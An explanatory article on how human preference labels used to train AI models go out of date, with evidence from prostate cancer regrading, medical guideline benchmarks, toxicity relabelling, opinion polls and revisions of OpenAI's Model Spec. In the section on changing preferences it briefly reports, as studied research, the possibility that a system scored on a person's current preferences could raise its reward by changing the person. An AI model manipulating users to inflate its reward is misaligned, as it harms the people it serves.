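# Drift between old human feedback and current human judgement, and when to re-annotate

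## How human judgements are built into models, and what can change afterwards

In machine learning, human feedback means the labels, ratings or choices between responses that people give and developers use to train or test a model. Developers of chat assistants rely on it to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains one model to predict human choices, then trains the assistant to produce responses that the first model scores highly.

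People give this feedback in a particular month, under particular written instructions, knowing what people knew at the time. The assistant goes on reproducing their judgements for as long as it stays in use. Meanwhile new evidence comes in, expert panels change their members and manners shift, so the assistant's behaviour can come to differ from what the relevant people would now choose. Judgement drift is a systematic change over time in the label that those people would give to the same item. The direct remedy is re-annotation, which means collecting new human labels for items that already have them, under the current standard. (A standard is the rule, written or unwritten, by which a rater turns an item into a label.)

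### From comparisons to behaviour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train software agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a score. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took three to five seconds. While they did this, the agent kept acting and producing new clips, and a neural network adjusted its estimate of the reward to fit all the comparisons so far. The agent used that estimate as its reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

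Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and their three steps became the standard pipeline. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into pairwise comparisons, 36 for a ranking of nine. The developers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer by giving each one a single number. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model trained by imitation.

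No rater takes part in that last step, where the reward model stands in for the forty contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors' preferences depended on the instructions, on being paid for the work, and on who was paying. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one person. There is some evidence that the preferences the models learned were not entirely specific to those individuals. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. But all of the contractors worked on the same project in the same period, so the test did not measure whether that accuracy would hold over time.

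Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimisation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that both methods freeze the signal when the data is collected, and the deployed model then optimises against "a static snapshot of preferences".

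### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to a number, reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the reward of response a, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose r(a) = 2.0 and r(b) = 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that raters will choose a over b 77 times in 100. Adding 5 to both rewards would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

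In training, the developer fits r to the raters' choices by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes those choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 77 of 100 raters chose a, its reward ends up about 1.2 higher than the alternative's.

r depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the date. Suppose the 77 in 100 came from raters in 2022, and in 2026 another 100 similar raters choose a only 40 times. On their own, the new choices would give a gap of about −0.41. When the two batches are pooled, a has won 117 of 200 comparisons, or 58.5%, which gives a gap of 0.34. The fitted model therefore predicts a mild preference for a, which is too weak for the 2022 raters and in the wrong direction for the 2026 raters. The formula cannot distinguish a population that changed its mind from one that was always divided, so real change shows up as label noise,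 as *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) notes before proposing a training method for drifting preferences. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but that chance is the same every year, so it doesn't account for a change in preferences.

### Input drift, judgement drift and annotation drift

It helps to write down everything that a label depends on:

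P(label | item, rater, instructions, time)

This is the probability that a particular rater gives a particular item a certain label, under given instructions and at a given time. The item may be a forum post, an X-ray or a pair of responses. "Instructions" can be read broadly to include the interface and anything else the labelling project shows the rater. A reward model keeps only the item and averages over the rater, instructions and time. The labels collected in a month depend on both this probability and that month's mix of items, raters and instructions, so they can change when either one does.

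Input drift is a change in the items a model receives while the standard for judging them stays the same. For example, a bank trains an assistant when most customers ask about cheques, and a few years later most ask about paying by phone. A good answer is still judged the same way, but the model was trained on few questions about phone payments.

Annotation drift is a change in labels caused by the labelling process, such as new staff, instructions or interface. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, shows one preference form with a five-point scale and a tie in the middle, and another with eight points and no tie. If a company moves from the first form to the second, raters have to pick a winner for pairs they used to mark as equal, even though their opinions haven't changed. The term comes from *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* by Côté, Nikanjam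 and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 42 practitioners and heard that labels shifted when team members left or when someone changed the procedure. One interviewee lost a good deal of usable training data because there was no rule for converting old labels to the new procedure.

Judgement drift occurs when the relevant people give a different label to the same item under the same labelling process. For example, raters might be asked which of two versions of a business letter is more courteous, where one version opens with "Dear Sirs". Raters forty years ago would probably have seen nothing wrong with that opening, but many raters today would mark it down.

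General machine learning has older terms for some of these changes, but they group the changes differently. Côté and colleagues use "data drift" for a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, and "concept drift" for a change in the function that maps inputs to labels. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, write concept drift as a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the input, and count changed annotating criteria among the causes of such shifts. Because this notation includes only X and Y, it does not distinguish a changed standard from a changed labelling team. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a practical guide from Bloomberg, defines data drift even more loosely, as any slow change in the distribution of labels or features. It concludes that "there is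 no static data" and that every project needs a permanent budget for fresh annotation. This is sound advice, but a monitor based on the guide's definition would detect all three kinds of drift without telling them apart.

Annotation drift and judgement drift are not always easy to tell apart, especially when the instructions change. Ouyang and colleagues rewrote their instructions during the project, partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. Their contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Labels from the two phases could therefore differ markedly even if no contractor had changed their mind, which would be annotation drift. But a developer may also rewrite the instructions because the people whose judgement counts now reject the old labels, in which case the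 new wording reflects judgement drift.

Judgement drift has three sources. One is a change in what annotators know. Suppose a pharmacist compares two answers about taking a pair of medicines together and picks the one that says the combination is safe. If a new trial then finds a dangerous interaction, the same pharmacist, with the same values, would pick the other answer.

Labels can also change when the membership of an expert panel changes. In fields such as medicine, the label of record may be a panel's majority vote. If a panel of nine voted five to four for treating a borderline case, replacing one retiring member can reverse the decision, with no new evidence and no member changing their mind. In the formula this is a change of rater, just like a change of labelling staff, but the panel has the authority to set the standard that hired annotators apply.

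The last source of drift is change in what people find acceptable. Current raters may have the same information as earlier raters about a joke that mocks someone's accent, but find it less funny. No new evidence, such as a trial result, explains the change, and different groups' views may shift at different speeds or in opposite directions.

### When the labels stay right but the model has outgrown them

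A reward model can also fail when every label is still correct. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the labels could not be wrong because a program, instead of a human, compared the clips by the game's true score. The researchers collected comparisons throughout training in one version and only at the start in another. With only early comparisons, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips showed an agent that could barely play, so they covered only part of what the reward depends on. The improved agent then reached situations that the comparisons did not cover.

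Language models have the same problem. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat model of that name, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the chat model's responses change. The developers therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest version before each round of tuning. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the other one. A label that ranks one mediocre answer above another therefore stays true but is of little use for choosing between two good ones.

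For the reward model, this is a form of input drift caused by the training itself, since the items are responses and the training changes the responses. Raters would give the old pairs the same labels again, so the developer needs new pairs rather than re-annotation.

In production the two problems occur together. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a series of reward models, each trained with a newer batch of preference data added. Each model improved on the newly added batch, but accuracy on older batches stayed about the same. The paper interprets this as a sign that each batch holds fairly distinct preference patterns. Judgement drift could explain those differences, but new model responses, new users or new raters could explain them equally well, and accuracy per batch cannot show which is responsible.

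### How the assumption of fixed preferences came into question

The founding work took fixed preferences for granted. Christiano and colleagues defined a person's preferences as the output of a reward function of observations and actions, with no term for time. They chose learning algorithms that could cope with changing rewards, but only because the network's estimate of the reward changed during training, not because the person might change. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues discussed at length whose preferences the model was learning, but not what time those preferences dated from.

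*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) observed that human preferences drift constantly with experience, while a reward model compresses them into a single function. Casper and colleagues listed this among the open problems of RLHF in the same year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalised the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind and may differ at every step. Ordinary reward modelling can be read as learning R_θ₀, the reward at the time of data collection, and maximising it at every later step. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user endorses at the outset, including unhealthy habits of thought, and keeps encouraging it after the user would have begun to doubt it. Scoring each step by the person's current state creates another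 problem, since a system can then score higher by changing the person.

Later, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) objected that applications rest on preferences recorded in a single session, and Tomašev and colleagues simulated societies in which assistants hold their users to outdated values. The simulation, like Carroll and colleagues' examples, shows what would follow if preferences changed, but how much they have changed in practice has to be measured.

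Tomašev and colleagues also relay an argument by Zhi-Xuan and others that an annotator's preference for one response is better understood as a judgement that it meets the criteria for a good response of its kind than as an end user's private taste. If that is right, keeping a model current is more a matter of following changes in those criteria, many of them unwritten, than of tracking changes in personal taste.

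### What can go stale

Training labels become outdated as human judgements change, and so does everything built from them. A reward model reflects the judgements people made when its comparisons were collected, even if a developer downloads it years later and uses it on a new assistant.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score outputs in place of human raters. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) recommends having an off-the-shelf language model score responses directly during training, because a separately trained reward model becomes "stale" as the assistant's responses change. This deals with outgrown comparisons but not with judgement drift, because the judge's standard for a good answer comes from its training data and prompt, which reflect the time they were written. Replacing the judge with a newer version may also change the scores because the judge itself is different, a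 form of annotation drift similar to that caused by a change of human annotators.

Outdated labels are most misleading in test sets, because developers use test sets to look for drift. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items with yes-or-no labels from 2022, and the relevant people would now reverse 80 of them. A model trained on labels of the same age matches the old answers on 95% of both the unchanged and the reversed items, so it scores 95% on the test set. Measured against current judgement, it scores only 87.8%, because it gets 874 of the 920 unchanged items right but only 4 of the 80 reversed ones. A retrained model that matches current judgement on 95% of both groups would score 87.8% on the old labels, so a developer who relied on those scores would reject the better model.

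## How far expert standards and social norms have moved under old labels

To measure how far a standard has moved, someone has to relabel old items and compare the new labels with the old ones. This rarely happens, because relabelling an item costs about as much as labelling a new one and does not enlarge the dataset. Pathology has some of the best evidence because hospitals keep glass slides and their original diagnoses for decades, so a pathologist today can examine the same tissue a colleague examined thirty years ago.

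### Prostate cancer grades

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shapes of its glands under a microscope. The Gleason system, which dates from the late 1960s and 1970s, numbers these patterns from 1 (closest to normal tissue) to 5. The original score was the sum of the numbers for the most common and second most common patterns, so tissue that was mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scored 3 + 4 = 7. A man with a score of 6 can often choose active surveillance (regular tests instead of surgery or radiotherapy), but treatment is more likely with a score of 7.

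The International Society of Urological Pathology revised the Gleason grading system at conferences in 2005, 2014 and 2019, according to *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2025). The 2005 conference eliminated patterns 1 and 2 and moved several appearances up the scale. *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System* reports that pathologists now assign pattern 4 to almost all cribriform (sieve-like) glands and to fused and poorly formed ones, and pattern 5 to individual cells that once counted as pattern 3. The conference also changed how pathologists score biopsies, and they now add the most common pattern to the highest one. A biopsy that a pathologist reads as 70% pattern 3, 25% pattern 4 and 5% pattern 5 scored 3 + 4 = 7 under the old rule and scores 3 + 5 = 8 under the new one.

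In 2014 the society widened pattern 4 again and introduced five Grade Groups. Some of the groups only renamed old scores, with 6 becoming Group 1 and 8 becoming Group 4. But a score of 7 was split into Group 2 (3 + 4) and Group 3 (4 + 3), so nobody can convert an old record that holds only the total without going back to the report or the slide. The 2019 conference also required pathologists to report the percentage of pattern 4 and any cribriform growth, according to Pasecinic, Novacescu and colleagues (2026), in *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy*. Earlier records may have neither label.

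Grades had started to rise before any of these conferences met. Peter Albertsen and colleagues at the University of Connecticut collected the slides and original scores of 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. In 2002–2004 a pathologist with prostate expertise reread the slides without knowing the original scores. Of the 454 biopsies that had originally scored 6, 171 (38%) received a higher score and 22 (5%) a lower one, according to Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review that covers four such rereadings. Across all 1,858 men, the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8 and about 55% of specimens scored higher, according to the university's press release, UConn Health Center's *Improvements in Prostate Cancer Survival Rates May Be Result of Classification Change* (2005).

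According to the press release, the scoring system itself had not changed in the preceding decade, so new rules cannot explain the rise. Albertsen suggested that pathologists may have grown reluctant to give biopsies a low score because the grade often turned out higher after a surgeon removed the whole prostate. If so, pathologists had changed how they graded years before the written standard changed.

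The study's main weakness is that the reader changed along with the date. One specialist replaced the original pathologists, whose number and training Semsarian and colleagues list as unspecified. Two more pathologists reviewed samples of the slides and also scored them higher than the original readings, so the result probably didn't come from one unusually strict reader. But specialists may have graded higher than general pathologists in 1990 too, as another study in the same review, by Egevad and colleagues, suggests. They asked 73 pathologists and 12 trainees to grade 20 images that an expert panel had also graded. Of the 1,700 readings, 22.5% were lower than the experts' grade and 7.0% were higher. The passage of time didn't cause this gap, so some of Albertsen's 38% may also come from a difference between kinds of reader.

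Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by having two pathologists reread slides they had graded themselves in 1989–1991. In 2000, without seeing their earlier diagnoses, they raised the grades of 8 of 23 biopsies and lowered 2, and raised the grades of 2 of 15 surgical specimens and lowered none. If ordinary inconsistency raised and lowered grades equally often, a split at least as uneven as the 8 to 2 for biopsies would occur about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the combined 10 to 2 about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence from a very small sample, but it is the only one of the four rereadings done by the original readers, and the grades moved in the same direction as in Albertsen's.

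The other two studies in the review found larger changes, but Semsarian and colleagues rate both as being at high risk of bias. In 1998, one pathologist in Chism and colleagues' study reread biopsies from 1987–1993 and raised the scores of 17 of the 23 that had scored 6. In Swanson and colleagues' study (2020), one specialist reread 499 surgical specimens from 1985–1995, raising the scores of 66% and lowering 3%. The 66% is a share of all the specimens, including those that started above 6, so it isn't directly comparable with Albertsen's 38%. Semsarian and colleagues attribute the upward trend partly to the revised rules and partly to pathologists shifting their thresholds without recording it. No one has worked out how much each contributed.

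In *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients*, a single pathologist regraded surgical specimens under the 2014 criteria, and 200 patients (36.0%) moved from a score of 6 to a score of 7 or higher.

Urologists also use "upgrading" when a biopsy score turns out lower than the score of the whole prostate after surgery, so many published upgrading figures don't measure a change in standards. Pasecinic and colleagues cite a Johns Hopkins series in which 36.3% of biopsies scoring 5 or 6 were followed by a score of at least 7 at surgery. That figure is almost the same as the ones above, but it compares two samples of tissue under one standard, and the scores can differ because the needle missed the worst part of the tumour.

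### How regrading can make survival appear to improve

When a standard changes, statistics grouped by label change too, even if the cases stay the same. Suppose 100 men have tumours scored 6 and another 100 have tumours scored 7. Among the men with a 6, 60 have mild tumours, and 3 of them die within ten years. The other 40 have borderline tumours, and 8 of them die in that time. Among the men with a 7, 30 die. Ten-year mortality is therefore 11% for a score of 6 and 30% for a score of 7.

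Now pathologists become stricter and give the 40 borderline tumours a 7. The group with a 6 shrinks to 60 men, of whom 3 (5%) died. The group with a 7 grows to 140 men, of whom 38 (about 27%) died. Survival has improved in both groups, although the same 41 men died. Both rates improved because the borderline men had a higher death rate than the rest of their old group and a lower one than the men already in their new group.

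Albertsen's team found this effect in their own data, where the new scores made prostate cancer mortality appear 28% lower than standardised historical rates, although the number of deaths was the same. Albertsen warned of "a false sense of therapeutic accomplishment". In an interview for Urology Times' *decade long gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, he compared the shift to inflation and advised researchers who compare against historical patients to have the old slides reread.

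The same arithmetic can mislead a content moderation team. Suppose borderline posts draw more complaints than other acceptable posts but fewer than plainly toxic ones. If moderators start to label the borderline posts toxic, complaints per post fall in both categories, and the team may conclude that its new filter is working.

Old scores are a poor reference for testing an AI grader. Ji and colleagues plan to test a system on Swedish biopsies from 1998–2015, after training it on slides that clinics collected between 2012 and 2023. They list differences between the reporting guidelines behind the two sets as a limitation. They use the annotations of one pathologist, who covered most of the slides, as their main reference, which keeps the reader constant across all the years. They also note that earlier tests of AI graders have largely not examined the ageing of archived specimens. Ageing could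 affect human rereadings too, since a slide is slightly different after its stain has faded for twelve years.

### Revised clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines, which medical societies revise every few years, show how written standards change across all of medicine, whereas slides show changes case by case. Two benchmarks from 2026 test language models using successive versions of the same guideline.

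Guan, Jin and colleagues built TempoMed-Bench for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026). They collected 23,195 candidate papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and used a language model to link guidelines issued by the same organisation on the same topic. This gave 3,411 chains of versions. Where they had the full text, one language model extracted differences between the current version and each older one, and another checked them. One example is the Korean obesity guideline, whose advice on drug treatment changed between 2018 and 2024 as new medicines arrived.

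Each of the 721 differences became a multiple-choice question. One option matches the current guideline, one matches the superseded guideline, two are plausible but match neither, and the last is "I don't know". GPT-5, now an old model, chose the current answer 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1%. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 53.6% and 27.1%. The two options that match neither guideline give a rough idea of how much of this is guesswork. GPT-5 picked them 2.9% of the time combined, or about 1.4% each, so it chose the superseded answer roughly ten times as often as either of them. Some of that difference may come from wording, because an old recommendation usually resembles the new one more closely than an invented alternative does.

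Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell gradually as the year of the current guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They suggest that recent guidance appears less often in the training text because fewer authors have had time to cite it. A model can therefore be out of date on a recommendation issued well before its cutoff.

Models also confuse old and current guidelines. When Guan and colleagues named the year of the older guideline in the question, accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance. They also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new statements as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at about the right year in only 3.6% of cases. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to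 76.6%. In one failure the researchers examined, the model had found the right guideline but then retrieved documents that conflicted with it.

Putting the new guideline in the prompt might let a developer avoid relabelling. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, starts from the chains in TempoMed-Bench but keeps only pairs in which the later document directly revises the earlier one. They had full text for 379 such pairs. GPT-5 extracted changes in the recommendations and then, in a separate step, checked each one against both documents. Of the 1,849 candidate changes, 1,709 passed this check.

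These came from 308 of the 379 pairs, so about 81% of revisions changed at least one recommendation in substance. Those revisions changed between five and six recommendations on average. A guideline may contain dozens of recommendations, and Zeng and colleagues did not count the ones that stayed the same, so the 81% is not the share of medical labels that go out of date with each revision. GPT-5 may also have missed changes, since its instructions favoured precision.

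How many old labels become wrong also depends on the kind of change. The largest group, 541 of the 1,709, is additions, where the earlier guideline had no such recommendation. Only 73 are replacements and 75 are removals. Many of the others adjust a threshold, a dose or the group of patients who qualify, and even a conspicuous change of this kind can leave most old labels correct. If a guideline lowers the blood pressure at which treatment should begin from 150 to 140, labels for patients at 130 or 160 stay correct, and only those for patients between the two thresholds reverse.

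In the main test, Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for a current recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether each response recognised that the guidance had changed, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the change. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model used for the detailed analyses, recognised 90.8% of revisions, was clinically correct on 80.2% and fully incorporated 58.5%, a gap of 32.3 percentage points between recognition and full incorporation. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% and fully incorporated 77.9%, a gap of 20.1 points.

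Larger Qwen3 models did better overall, but the gap between recognising changes and fully incorporating them did not clearly narrow. Going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters changed the gap by −1.5 points (confidence interval −3.9 to 0.8). The gap was widest where one recommendation had replaced another. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of these changes and fully incorporated 41.1%.

Two clinicians graded 300 of the responses a little more harshly than GPT-5 did. They judged that 277 recognised the change and 156 fully incorporated it. Of the 144 that did not fully incorporate it, 61 were clinically incorrect. The other 83 were incomplete but still compatible with the new guidance, so the reported gap overstates how often a patient would get wrong advice.

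Retention of old guidance also explains little of the gap. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses retained outdated content, and common faults included omitting a qualifier or misstating the strength of a recommendation. An instruction to prioritise the updated evidence cut outdated content to 4.3%, but full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. The prompt contained the old recommendation, which may have contributed to some of the retention.

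Both benchmarks test model outputs, and neither separates the effect of old human feedback from that of old text in the training data. But they show that written standards change often, and that giving a model the new standard at the time of use only partly fixes the problem. Giving an LLM judge a revised rubric would presumably also be only a partial fix, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

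### Toxicity labels from 2017, 2022 and 2023

No consensus conference sets social norms, and good evidence of how they have moved is harder to find. The closest equivalent to rereading old slides is the relabelling of Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from news sites that developers have often used to train toxicity classifiers. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared three rounds of labels for these comments. The original labels date from 2017. In 2022, three separate groups labelled comments again: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group who belonged to neither. For the 2023 round, Dutta and colleagues recruited ten raters with experience of subjective material, who all labelled the same 50 comments.

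They did not report how many comments changed label. They reported agreement, starting with agreement inside each group on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For toxicity it was 0.136 among the 2017 raters and between 0.202 and 0.268 in the 2022 groups. With so little agreement inside a group, two groups are bound to disagree as well, even if they apply the same standard. The researchers therefore also calculated a normalised figure:

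normalised agreement = agreement between A and B / √(agreement within A × agreement within B)

A value near 1 means that members of different groups agree about as well as members of the same group. Agreement between the 2017 raters and the 2022 control group was 0.117, and √(0.136 × 0.240) is about 0.181, so the normalised value is 0.117 / 0.181, or about 0.65.

The normalised values ranged from 0.80 to 0.84 across the three pairs of 2022 groups, and from 0.57 to 0.66 between the 2017 raters and the 2022 groups. By this measure, raters five years apart differed more than raters of different identities in the same year, as one would expect if norms had drifted.

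But the 2023 labels do not fit this explanation. If the standard had moved steadily, the 2023 raters should have been closer to those of 2022 than to those of 2017, but they agreed more with the 2017 raters. Normalised agreement with the 2017 labels was 0.73 for the more experienced 2023 raters and 0.85 for the less experienced ones, compared with 0.19 and 0.42 with the 2022 control group. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the raters' background mattered more than the date.

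That conclusion rests on ten people and 50 comments, which the researchers chose to span different levels of disagreement, so the sample is not typical of the collection. The safer reading is that these data cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of changing raters, because the rater pool changed at every date. Even if norms did shift between 2017 and 2022, agreement figures cannot show whether raters became stricter or more tolerant.

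A change in the rater pool can easily produce such differences. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a framework for documenting who labelled a dataset, collects evidence that raters are not interchangeable. In one study it cites, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods labelled Twitter images for signs of gang violence very differently from graduate students in social work who had trained for the task. It also notes that more than 60% of US crowdworkers are women, while crowdworkers in most other countries are disproportionately men. A company that moves its labelling contract abroad to save money may therefore change the sex ratio of its raters unintentionally.

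### What attitude surveys add

Opinion polls solve part of this problem. A pollster puts the same question to a new representative sample every few years, so the question works as an anchor item, an unchanged item that people judge again at intervals. Each sample contains different people but represents the same country.

In Gallup's polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958 and 94% approved in 2021. Support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. A classifier trained in 1996 to predict which remarks about gay couples most people found acceptable would now be wrong about many of those remarks.

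Groups can move in different directions while the national average barely changes. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 to 41% by 2025, while support among Democrats reached 88%. A developer who retrained on the national average over those four years would have seen little change and missed the widening split.

Polls have confounds too. Part of any long-run change comes from older people dying and younger people reaching voting age, so the public's answer can shift without any individual changing their mind. This hardly matters for a model that is supposed to reflect current public judgement, but it means that relabelling by the original raters would understate the change. Even the wording of anchor items can change. Gallup's 1958 question referred to "colored people", and Gallup later reworded it because norms around the term had also shifted.

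The bigger limitation is that poll respondents judge a general principle, while raters label a particular sentence. A 44-point change in views on same-sex marriage doesn't mean that 44% of labels on comments about gay people would change, because many of those comments were plainly abusive or plainly harmless in 1996 and still are. Surveys are better evidence for which topics to recheck than for how many labels in them are out of date.

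### Published rules for model behaviour

Developers of chat assistants write their own standards, and some publish them. Since May 2024, OpenAI has released dated versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Because the versions are public, anyone can identify the month when the correct label for a response changed.

The standard for graphic violence in fiction has changed. The May 2024 version told the assistant not to produce content unsuitable for a professional setting, such as extreme gore. The February 2025 version made an exception for creative and certain other contexts. If a novelist asks for a gory battle scene, a rater comparing a response that writes it with one that politely declines should prefer the refusal under the first version and the scene under the second.

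Other revisions make a label depend on information that older data may not include. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18, so a romantic role-play that is acceptable for an adult can be wrong for a teenager. If a developer never recorded the user's age group, annotators can't determine the right label for an old conversation by rereading it.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). The company now expects models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. If raters assigned a label by checking a response against one of the retired rules, that rule no longer justifies the label. Many of these labels may still be right, but someone would have to judge the responses again to know.

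A developer may change its policy in response to public opinion, a lawsuit or a competitor, so the change shows that the official standard moved on a certain date but not whether users' own judgements moved with it. OpenAI has not published a set of responses labelled under both an old and a new version of its policy, so the share of labels that each revision reversed is unknown.

### Share of labels changed, by domain

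The percentages in this table have different denominators, and only the first four rows count labels on individual items. None of the percentages is adjusted for how often raters would have disagreed even if standards and norms had not changed.

| Domain | Interval | Share of labels changed | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate biopsies originally scored 6, Albertsen's study | 1990–1992 to 2002–2004 | 43% (38% up, 5% down) | One specialist replaced the original readers |
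| Prostate biopsies of all scores, Smith's study | 1989–1991 to 2000 | 43% (8 up and 2 down, of 23) | Same two readers, but a tiny sample |
| Prostate surgical specimens of all scores, Swanson's study | 1985–1995 to a rereading published in 2020 | 69% (66% up, 3% down) | Reader and written rules both changed |
| Prostate surgical specimens regraded under the 2014 rules | Before and after the 2014 revision | 36% moved up from a score of 6 | One pathologist did all the regrading |
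| Clinical guidelines in ChronoEvo | One version to the next | Unknown; 81% of revisions changed at least one recommendation | GPT-5 found and checked the changes |
| Toxicity of Civil Comments | 2017 to 2022 and 2023 | Not reported; only agreement between groups | A different rater pool at each date |
| US approval of marriage between Black and white people | 1958 to 2021 | No item labels; approval rose by 90 points | New wording and a new generation |
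| OpenAI's Model Spec | May 2024 to October 2026 | Not measured | The developer sets the standard |

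## Measuring ordinary inconsistency before calling a change drift

People often label the same item differently a few days later, even when their instructions and opinions haven't changed. Some of the old biopsies and comments would therefore have received different labels on re-annotation even if the standard had stayed the same. The noise floor is the rate at which repeated labels differ when the standard has not changed. If 20% of old labels change on re-annotation and the noise floor is 18%, there is little evidence of judgement drift. If the noise floor is 4%, ordinary inconsistency leaves most of the changes unexplained.

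Researchers rarely measure how often annotators agree with themselves when they label the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this. Most of those that gave the time between the two labels had repeated the items in the same session, when annotators may remember their first answer.

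### The kidney-allocation study

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports one of the most detailed measurements, using the moral question of which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon recruited 1,410 members of the public for up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. In each session, participants made 60 comparisons between two hypothetical patients, each described by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

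Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make participants less likely to recognise the repeats. In the two easiest comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

response stability = times the person gave their more frequent answer / times they saw the comparison

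Someone who chose Patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. Average instability was between 6% and 20%, and was lowest for the two easiest comparisons. The measure overstates the stability of inconsistent people, because a person's "usual" answer is whichever they gave more often. A participant who answered by coin toss at all six showings across three sessions would have an average stability of about 0.66, not 0.5.

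Answers were less stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied, and when the person weighed more features. The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise, but noise would also produce the first pattern. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time, so repeated answers change most often on the closest pairs.

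The repeated comparisons show whether answers changed, but not whether the person's way of deciding did. To study that, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices on 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected the agreement between them for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

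If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Model stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

Even a perfectly consistent person would score below 1 on this measure. In a smaller, earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) made up a fixed rule that chooses the patient who has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on. They applied the rule to the comparisons that real participants had seen and fitted a model to its answers from each session. Those models agreed with one another 88.6% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the models of real people. More than half of the apparent disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from fitting a model to so few answers.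 Correcting for chance agreement does not remove this error.

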